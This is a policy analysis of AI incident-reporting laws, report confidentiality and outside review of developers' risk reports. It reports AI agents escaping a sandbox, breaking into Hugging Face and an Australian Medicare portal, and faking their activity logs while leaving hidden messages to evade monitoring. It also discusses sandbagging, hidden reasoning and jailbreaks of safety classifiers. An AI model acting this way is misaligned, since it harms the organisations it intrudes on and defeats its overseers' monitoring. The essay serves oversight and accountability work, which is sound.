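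The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of incident than either state law. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to health or property. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. But a developer that never releases a model could argue that the Code's reporting duties don't apply to it, as it could with a Model Report.

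### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-horizon model, designed to work on long tasks with little human help. The model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment that could reach the internet only through a service that fetches software packages. It then posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

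SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. The post isn't known to have injured anyone, and a model can find a way out of a sandbox without deceiving its developer. If the model had also hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitors, the incident might have fallen under the law's deception category. OpenAI couldn't have relied on the exception for evaluations, because staff were using the model rather than testing it for deception. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

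The EU Code probably didn't require a report either, because a single post to a public website would hardly be a serious cybersecurity breach. KQED doesn't give the date of the escape, so its readers can't tell how long OpenAI had known about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face gave the first public account of the attack on its systems on 16 July, saying that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It had detected and stopped the intruder by itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

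On 21 July, OpenAI said that the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had been testing the models, with their refusals weakened, on a benchmark of hacking skills, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had already detected irregular activity in May.

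If SB 53 covered the attack and OpenAI discovered its models' role on 21 July, a report was due by 5 August. But Cal OES doesn't think one was due. Jonathan Snow, who runs its homeland security division, told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He also described the recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as voluntary. John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI at the hearing, declined to classify the incident until the company had finished its investigation.

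Snow was probably right about the three categories that depend on harm, because nobody has reported an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. It is less clear that he was right about deception. METR later found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages for each other and had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a deceptive way to defeat monitoring.

SB 53's exception for incidents during evaluations applies only to the law's fourth category of incident, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking. KQED and Mission Local both suggest that the exception covers evaluations in general.

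Cal OES could still argue that the attack didn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, because breaking into one company to find the answers to a test falls far short of the harm that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The opposite argument is that agents able to do this while falsifying their logs could do much greater damage elsewhere. SB 53 doesn't specify how much evidence of increased risk is enough.

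Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. If OpenAI's learning about the logs counted as discovering a critical safety incident, it had 15 days from then to report the incident, so the deadline was no later than mid-September. Cal OES later told Mission Local, correctly, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but that leaves open whether the deception in this incident made it reportable.

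The EU Code more strongly supports Bastians and Herbosch's view that OpenAI had to report the attack. A cyberattack on another company fits well into the category of incidents that must be reported within five days, and one of the models was already public, which weakens the objection that EU law doesn't cover internal models. Counting from 21 July, the report was due by 26 July. OpenAI briefed the European Commission before disclosing the attack, but officials have not said whether the briefing was a formal incident report.

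### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. OpenAI's announcement had prompted Anthropic to check its records.

Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the California hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 test logs to find these incidents. (thezvi gives almost the same figure for instances of unintended internet access.)

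Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the models broke out of their test environments, but Guru said they didn't need to. An outside company that ran the evaluation had left internet access open, although the prompt stated that Claude had none. The organisations' names resembled those of the example targets in the prompt, and Guru said the models believed they were still in the exercise.

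If this account is right, SB 53 is less likely to cover these breaches than the attack on Hugging Face. Guru said that no customer data was affected, and she described a badly configured test rather than a model deceiving Anthropic. One of the models also wasn't a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

Anthropic looked for the breaches only after OpenAI's announcement, so it disclosed them within nine days of discovering them. That would have met California's 15-day deadline, but not necessarily New York's 72-hour or the EU Code's five-day deadline. Anthropic also told the three organisations, although SB 53's incident rules don't require this.

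The breaches had happened earlier, but California's 15-day deadline runs only from discovery. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might not have checked its logs and discovered the breaches, and the deadline would not have started.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It had already failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

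Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, through a review of past agent activity | 54 |
| 10 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, received an email but didn't notice it | 83 |
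| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff | 84 |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

The public found out in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach.

OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the breach before it notified the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better "to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

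The way OpenAI reported the breach caused some of the later delay. It wrote to an address the public uses for cybersecurity tips and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff initially rated the breach as low-impact, and they spent several days confirming the vulnerability before taking the portal offline. A report to an official responsible for AI incidents would probably have reached ministers sooner.

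SB 53 almost certainly didn't require OpenAI to report this breach. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patient-level records or personal information, and nobody has reported physical harm or deception by the agent. Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report the breach to Cal OES. The law doesn't mention sharing reports with foreign governments or require the developer to tell the victim.

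The EU Code would also have been difficult to apply. The breach resembles the cyberattacks in the Code's five-day category, but the model was unreleased and the victim was in Australia. Australia had no mandatory reporting regime for such incidents. Its government is now considering one, as is a US federal task force, according to MeriTalk (2026).

There were other incidents besides the Medicare breach. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, so it may find more incidents.

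By mid-September, OpenAI had set its own deadlines for public disclosure. An Australian official, summarising news reports, wrote that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 business days. If the 12-day period had applied to the Medicare breach, starting on 12 August, the public would have known by 28 August. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, and the official's summary gives no deadline for incidents that need a longer investigation.

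### Staff use, training and evaluation

The deadlines below would apply if each law had covered the incident, which it often didn't, and if New York's law had already been in force. The developer may have learned about the first three incidents before the date shown, which would make those deadlines earlier.

| Incident | What the model was doing | Developer knew by | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, five days | First known disclosure by the developer |
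|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post on GitHub | Internal work | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July | To the public, 20 July |
| Hugging Face | Test of hacking skills | 21 July | 5 August | 24 July | 26 July | To the public, 21 July, after briefing the Commission |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Test of hacking skills | 30 July | 14 August | 2 August | 4 August | To the public, 30 July, after briefing the Commission |
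| Medicare | Evaluation, according to OpenAI | 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 17 August | To Services Australia, 10 September |

OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach happened during an evaluation. But the company found the breach in a review of both evaluations and training runs, and the agent had been asked to research medical spending, not to hack anything. Someone who knew only what the agent had done couldn't easily tell whether it was being tested, trained or used for real work.

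In California this distinction matters only for deception. A model that deceives its developer during a training run, real work, or a test of some other skill can trigger the reporting duty, but not if the test was designed to find out whether the model would deceive its developer. This exception makes sense, because otherwise a company would have to report its safety tests whenever they found a problem.

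The EU's testing exemption may be much broader because it covers any testing before a model reaches the market, whatever the test was designed to find. Developers therefore have some reason to describe early internal work as an evaluation. A reporting form could discourage this by including questions about what task the model had, who would have used the result, and whether the test was designed to produce the reported behaviour.

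OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 explicitly mentions models "under training or evaluation". It would require developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This description fits the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach, but not a post on GitHub. The wording that Engadget quotes requires monitoring but doesn't specify who should receive a report or when.

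### Has any developer filed a report?

No public source shows that a developer has filed a critical safety incident report in California. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the portal. He replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but didn't say whether either had filed a report. Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

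She also thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful to the state than anything it would receive under SB 53. Those disclosures do contain more detail than the short description the law requires. But companies can choose which incidents to disclose, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about what the company left out.

California's complaint against OpenAI mentions more than 80 cases, which the state says is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the company failed to provide detailed information on dozens of the other incidents (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and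 will continue to share information.

That dispute concerns what OpenAI told investigators after the attack. None of NPR, Lecher or CBS News reports that the state accuses OpenAI of missing an SB 53 deadline. Such an accusation would be awkward because Cal OES had already said publicly that the attack didn't meet the threshold.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a developer could have filed a report without the public knowing. The first official evidence may come in Cal OES's first annual report on incidents. But that report will cover only incidents Cal OES has reviewed, so it may leave out the four cases if no developer or member of the public reported them.

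## Who should see the reports?

California keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records, so outsiders can't see what developers have told the state. But publishing the full reports could show a thief or a malicious employee where a company's defences are weak. One solution is to give different readers different versions.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal of this kind. Developers would describe their training methods and upcoming training runs only to governments. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with governments, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society, but not with the general public.

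Delaney and colleagues propose three documents specifically about the internal use of models. The public would get a summary, with redactions to protect intellectual property or public safety. Regulators would get a fuller report on misbehaviour by models, plus a separate confidential annex on insider threats.

| Information | Kolt and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Upcoming training runs | Governments only | Not requested |
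| Tests of whether a model misbehaves | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | Regulators in full, the public in summary |
| Tests of how much a model helps with weapons | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | Mainly regulators, in the annex |
| How the developer vets its staff | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | Mainly regulators, in the annex |

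Delaney and colleagues have the better approach to staff vetting, which is to limit who sees the details. A rival gains little from knowing how another company screens its employees, and a leak could help someone evade the screening. For the same reason, they note, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into their systems.

But their annex covers too much. It includes tests of whether a model helps with weapons, because they count the results as evidence of an insider's means. Anthropic published results from such a test in its system card for Mythos Preview. If the invented company Alder put its helpful-only model's virology score in the annex, the public would lose useful evidence, while an insider with access to the model could learn much the same by using it.

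### What each reader could do with a report

The public should see a redacted version of the reports. Journalists, researchers and customers can't inspect a developer, but they can compare its statements with its rivals' statements and with later events. They need the developer's conclusion, the main evidence for it, a few measurements that every developer reports in the same way, and a mark wherever the developer has removed something. They don't need to know exactly what triggers a monitor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, argues that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially if other models have already demonstrated those risks.

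Regulators need the full report and the technical annex on test methods. They can compare confidential answers from several companies and, if the law allows, order changes or seek penalties. Delaney and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't withhold important safety information merely because it is confidential if a regulator has the legal authority to see it.

**Security agencies.** Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients of reports in their fields than a single general office. The information they list for cybersecurity includes the locations of data centres used for training and known flaws in the developer's software. An agency that knew both and learned of a planned attack could warn the company.

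Government experts can also find weaknesses themselves. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The testers found several ways round them, including universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. But a security agency may want to use a model's hacking skills itself, which would make it a less impartial judge of whether the model is too dangerous.

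Outside assessors need the unredacted report and someone at the company who will answer their questions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, the company first told it that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. METR asked for details, which a reader of the public version wouldn't have known to do. Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR (2026) also received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

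**The board and staff.** Directors can stop a project or replace the chief executive, but only if they learn about a problem in time. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the decision to proceed depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models. The board and the trust also receive the internal feedback on the report, which can reveal staff objections that the final version might omit. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed the trust to request an outside review.

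Staff are well placed to spot false statements about their own work. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Without these protections, an employee who noticed an error might keep quiet.

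**Rival developers** can use the reports to check whether they have the same problem. Even a short description of a failure can help, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover three breaches of its own. Kolt and colleagues would leave the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data out of the reports that rivals see. They also propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. Developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith.

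Sharing reports only with companies that share their own gives companies a reason to join, but a company that refused would miss warnings. That is bad if the company has the flaw a warning describes and its models could harm people outside it. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every developer that might be affected.

### Would reports give away trade secrets?

Even a basic fact, such as how an internal model relates to a public one, could reveal that a company has started a new pretraining run. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell regulators and auditors immediately and the public after a short delay. They also suggest publishing relative figures instead of raw amounts of computing power. Alder could disclose that it used 40% more computing power for internal research than in the previous quarter without revealing how many chips it owns.

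METR's review is some evidence that redaction works. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that these details would plausibly help competitors and thought that publishing them would do little or nothing for safety.

The exception was Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 differed little from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this evidence, which was important to the report's conclusion, and the company added some details to the public version. Redaction can therefore protect most trade secrets, but someone independent needs to check whether the conclusion depends on what the company removed.

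Secrets are harder to protect when developers report to each other. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, because a technique for aligning a model can be a safeguard and also contribute to the model's capabilities. A company that shares such a technique helps its rivals build safer models and possibly more capable ones.

### Would they help thieves or malicious insiders?

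Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing a monitor might reveal a specific vulnerability, which describing alignment practices rarely does. Charnock and colleagues would give the public only a high-level account of the safeguards and send the details to regulators or trusted assessors through secure channels.

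*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more critical of secrecy. It argues from experience in computer security that "security through obscurity" won't work for AI, and that coordinated disclosure of flaws can make systems safer. The two positions are compatible, because in coordinated disclosure the people who can fix a flaw learn about it first. Alder could publish that its monitor catches 90% of known bad actions, but it should tell only regulators and assessors which kinds the monitor misses until it has fixed those gaps.

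Malicious insiders may see a report even if it is never published. If 200 employees read an unredacted report, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A company can reduce this danger by putting the details of its defences against insiders in a separate annex that only a few employees can read. It can still show many employees the evidence on misbehaving models.

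The annex would still be worth stealing. A regulator that held one from every frontier developer would have a list of weak points across the whole industry, so keeping the annexes confidential works only if the regulator's own security is good.

### Could a model learn from the report?

A future model might read about its developer's monitoring in its training data, or an agent might find the report while working. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider this when deciding what to redact from public summaries, although they think controlling what AI systems can read is generally easier.

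Developers can filter such documents out of the training data. In 2025 METR suggested that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies, so that a model would have to work them out itself. METR's review ends with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to exclude a document from training.

Filtering may miss a news article that describes the same monitoring without the canary string, and another company may not filter at all. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from finding the information by searching the web or opening its users' files. As Anthropic's automation index shows, an internal model may be able to read much of what staff write. Redaction keeps sensitive details out of the public version, but a company must also limit which of its own agents can open the full report.

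### Would rivals speed up?

Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly reported a large shift of computing power towards internal AI research, its competitors might feel pressure to do the same. They recommend sharing such figures only with regulators, or with assessors who have signed confidentiality agreements.

This reduces the risk from mandatory reports, but not from figures that companies choose to announce, such as Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's pretraining scores. Secrecy might make a race worse if each company assumes that its rivals are further ahead than they are.

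Sharing among developers is riskier in this respect than reporting to a regulator. Kolt and colleagues would withhold training details from rivals but share evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as long-term planning. From that evidence, every participant could learn how far the leading company had got. Limiting the exchange to incidents and ways to prevent them would avoid most of this problem, though rivals would get less warning of new dangers.

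### Would companies stop looking for problems?

A company that must publish its unfavourable findings has a reason to look less carefully for problems. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about internal governance. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Confidential review eases developers' fear of bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues add that it can make developers more open with reviewers. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from reports that go to rivals and independent experts. But they acknowledge that readers may be able to guess it from the tests, and this is especially likely when only a handful of companies train frontier models.

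Neither measure removes companies' fear that the regulator itself might find their practices inadequate. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in reporting. Legislators would have to draft these carefully, so that a company doesn't face a penalty merely for admitting that its monitors failed, but anyone injured by the failure can still bring a claim.

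This objection is the hardest to answer with redaction or confidentiality, because neither can reveal the result of a test that a company never ran. It is also stronger under a law like SB 53, which largely lets developers decide which assessments to do. Requiring a minimum set of tests would help, because companies could no longer avoid a bad result by skipping those tests.

### What secrecy costs

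When a report is confidential, outsiders can't find its mistakes. METR (2026) had non-public evidence when it concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. But the report and METR's review were both public, so other people could compare them and decide who was right. If Anthropic had sent the same argument only to a state office, only officials there could have caught the error.

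If the reports aren't public, outsiders can't compare companies. A regulator might notice that one developer reviews 80% of its models' changes to training code and another only 10%, but customers, employees and legislators wouldn't know. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, disclosure is much more likely to lead to accountability when it is public, because the media, researchers and civil society can act on it too, not only governments. The report also cautions that transparency alone doesn't guarantee accountability.

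The value of a confidential report depends almost entirely on the office that receives it. Kolt and colleagues say such an office needs good information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. They expect governments to need considerable time and talent to develop these. An office without technical staff might treat a report on a dangerous model as routine, and because the report is confidential, nobody outside the office would notice the mistake.

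### The precedent of bank supervision

Banks have long given regulators sensitive information in confidence. Examiners can inspect a bank's records and question its managers, and their findings usually stay secret. Charnock and colleagues cite the rules of American and British financial regulators as established ways to share confidential material. They also name New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, as a recipient of reports from AI developers in that state.

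The banking precedent shows that a regulator can routinely handle commercial secrets without publishing them. But an important reason for secrecy in banking doesn't apply to AI. If depositors hear that a bank is weak, they may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A model doesn't become more dangerous because customers learn that its developer reviews little of its code. Details that an attacker could exploit should stay secret, but they are a much narrower category than information that might damage confidence in the company.

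Banks also publish accounts in a standard form, so investors can compare banks without seeing the examiners' findings. AI developers publish nothing comparable about their internal use of models. A law that copied only the confidential part of bank supervision would therefore leave the public knowing less about AI developers than about banks.

Bank examiners also have more power and experience. They can check what a bank reports about itself, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES check a developer's summary. Examiners can learn from a long history of bank failures, while nobody has comparable data on catastrophes from the internal use of AI.

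Even experienced examiners can fail to act on what they find. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, American supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. The public saw the confidential findings only after the collapse. A regulator of AI developers could publish its findings after a fixed delay, perhaps two years, and remove any details that were still dangerous. Outsiders could then judge the regulator's work even if no disaster had occurred.

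## How can outsiders check the reports?

A developer has the models, the logs and the staff, so readers of an internal-use risk report usually can't tell whether it is false or leaves something out. Suppose Alder, the invented company, reports that experts review 40% of the changes its model makes to training code. A reader can ask whether 40% is enough but can't check whether the figure is true.

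An auditor with access to Alder's code repository could check its figure. If the auditor picked 200 changes at random and found signs of expert review for only 60 (30%), Alder's figure would almost certainly be wrong, because a true share of 40% would produce such a low result less than 1% of the time. But the auditor must draw the sample from complete records, because if Alder selects the changes, it can select ones that experts reviewed.

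Claims about a model's goals are much harder to verify. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could prove or disprove, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that Alder 5 passed 2,000 honeypot tests and still not know whether training had merely taught it to pass such tests.

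METR has run the most detailed public trials of outside review so far. It reviewed Anthropic's arguments in 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 it also did its own assessment of four companies.

### Reviewing Anthropic's pilot report

METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. Anthropic staff answered the METR team's questions in writing and on calls. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.

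METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had used for GPT-5, and asked the company to confirm or reject each assumption with a brief explanation. For example, METR wanted to know whether:

- Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability;
- anyone had altered the model's written reasoning or rewarded it for looking innocuous;
- earlier versions had deliberately underperformed in tests;
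- Anthropic's staff could get better performance from the model than METR could, for instance with tools that METR didn't have.

Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR couldn't publish the answers. To look for misrepresentations, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had managed to interview one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

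One interview is weak evidence. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew that an answer was false and would say so, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and ten would have an 89% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, since an employee with something awkward to reveal may prefer not to come forward.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Their main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought the model might have learned to act on simple misaligned goals, or to recognise a test, without writing out its reasoning. If so, good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests was less reassuring than the company claimed.

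The exchange also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others.

METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. More generally, METR said it had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and that its methods "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Anthropic could review the text for confidential information before publication but made no changes.

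### A survey of 16 employees

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research shows how much can depend on details that the public doesn't see. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, because it couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher. The model scored too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

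METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds problems with Anthropic's survey of its employees, starting with the answers they could choose. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic could therefore have reported that none of the 16 employees believed the model met the threshold, even if all of them had put the chance at 49%.

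The survey also told employees that it was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought both could lead people to understate what the model could do. Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said so. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

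METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that even if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research.

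Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto its publication, and did neither. METR was free to say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR also published two versions of the review, one about the report as Anthropic first released it and one that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

The review took two months, and METR published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic's staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview for over ten weeks, and the review didn't apply to that model.

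### Assessing four companies at once

For its Frontier Risk Report, also published in May, METR investigated for itself whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, rather than reviewing a company's assessment. It ran six benchmarks, four of them its own, and gave the companies' internal models eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

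METR concluded that a rogue deployment couldn't be highly robust, meaning that agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. But METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It says the broad evidence and deep access let it state these limits without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

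Besides the public report, METR prepared a private one for each company, as METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), confirms. According to METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over it.

METR still depended on the companies to describe how they used their models, how the models worked and what had gone wrong. If a company hadn't noticed an incident or chose not to mention it, METR was unlikely to learn about it. METR's main conclusions also describe agents at AI companies in general, so they don't show which company was most at risk. The assessment covered February and March, so its findings were at least seven weeks old when the public read them.

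METR can repeat this kind of assessment on a schedule, whether or not the companies release anything.

### How much assurance does a review give?

"Independently reviewed" can mean anything from one staff interview to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these reviews. At level 1, auditors examine a system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at its practices as a whole. At level 4, they verify claims continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

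METR says its 2025 review wasn't designed to withstand deception, so it was probably at level 1. The Frontier Risk Report had broader evidence and looked at practices across whole companies, so it was closer to level 2. If an internal-use risk report stated the level of assurance its reviewers could give, readers would know how much they still had to take on trust.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) discusses a narrower check, in which an outsider assesses whether a company has followed its own safety framework. This avoids much of the difficulty Cotra describes, because a reviewer can check a company's records to see whether it ran a promised test, without having to assess a model's goals. For example, a reviewer could look up when Anthropic determined that Mythos Preview was in scope, then check whether it published its analysis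 within the promised 30 days.

Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also warn that reviews cost money, can damage a company's reputation and give more people access to sensitive information. Companies could start with a minimal review and later give reviewers more evidence, publish more of the findings or let the findings affect decisions about a model. The main weakness is that a company can pass easily if its framework is undemanding.

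### Why put evaluators inside the company?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses many risks of internal use. A model might poison its successor's training long before release, and the danger also depends on whether the company monitors all its models and how it responds to warnings. A test of the final version couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but its examples support the argument.

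In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said these embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but they had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

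In negotiations, the companies offered less than they had pledged. Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. As recently as 5 October, they wanted strict editorial control. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently softened its position.

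Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

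These replies contradict little of the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators, and Reuters had seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can let the developer veto publication if it also decides what is confidential.

The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

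### The terms since October

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the August Risk Report's section on chemical and biological weapons.

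OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert OpenAI's control, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

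| Evaluator and company | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
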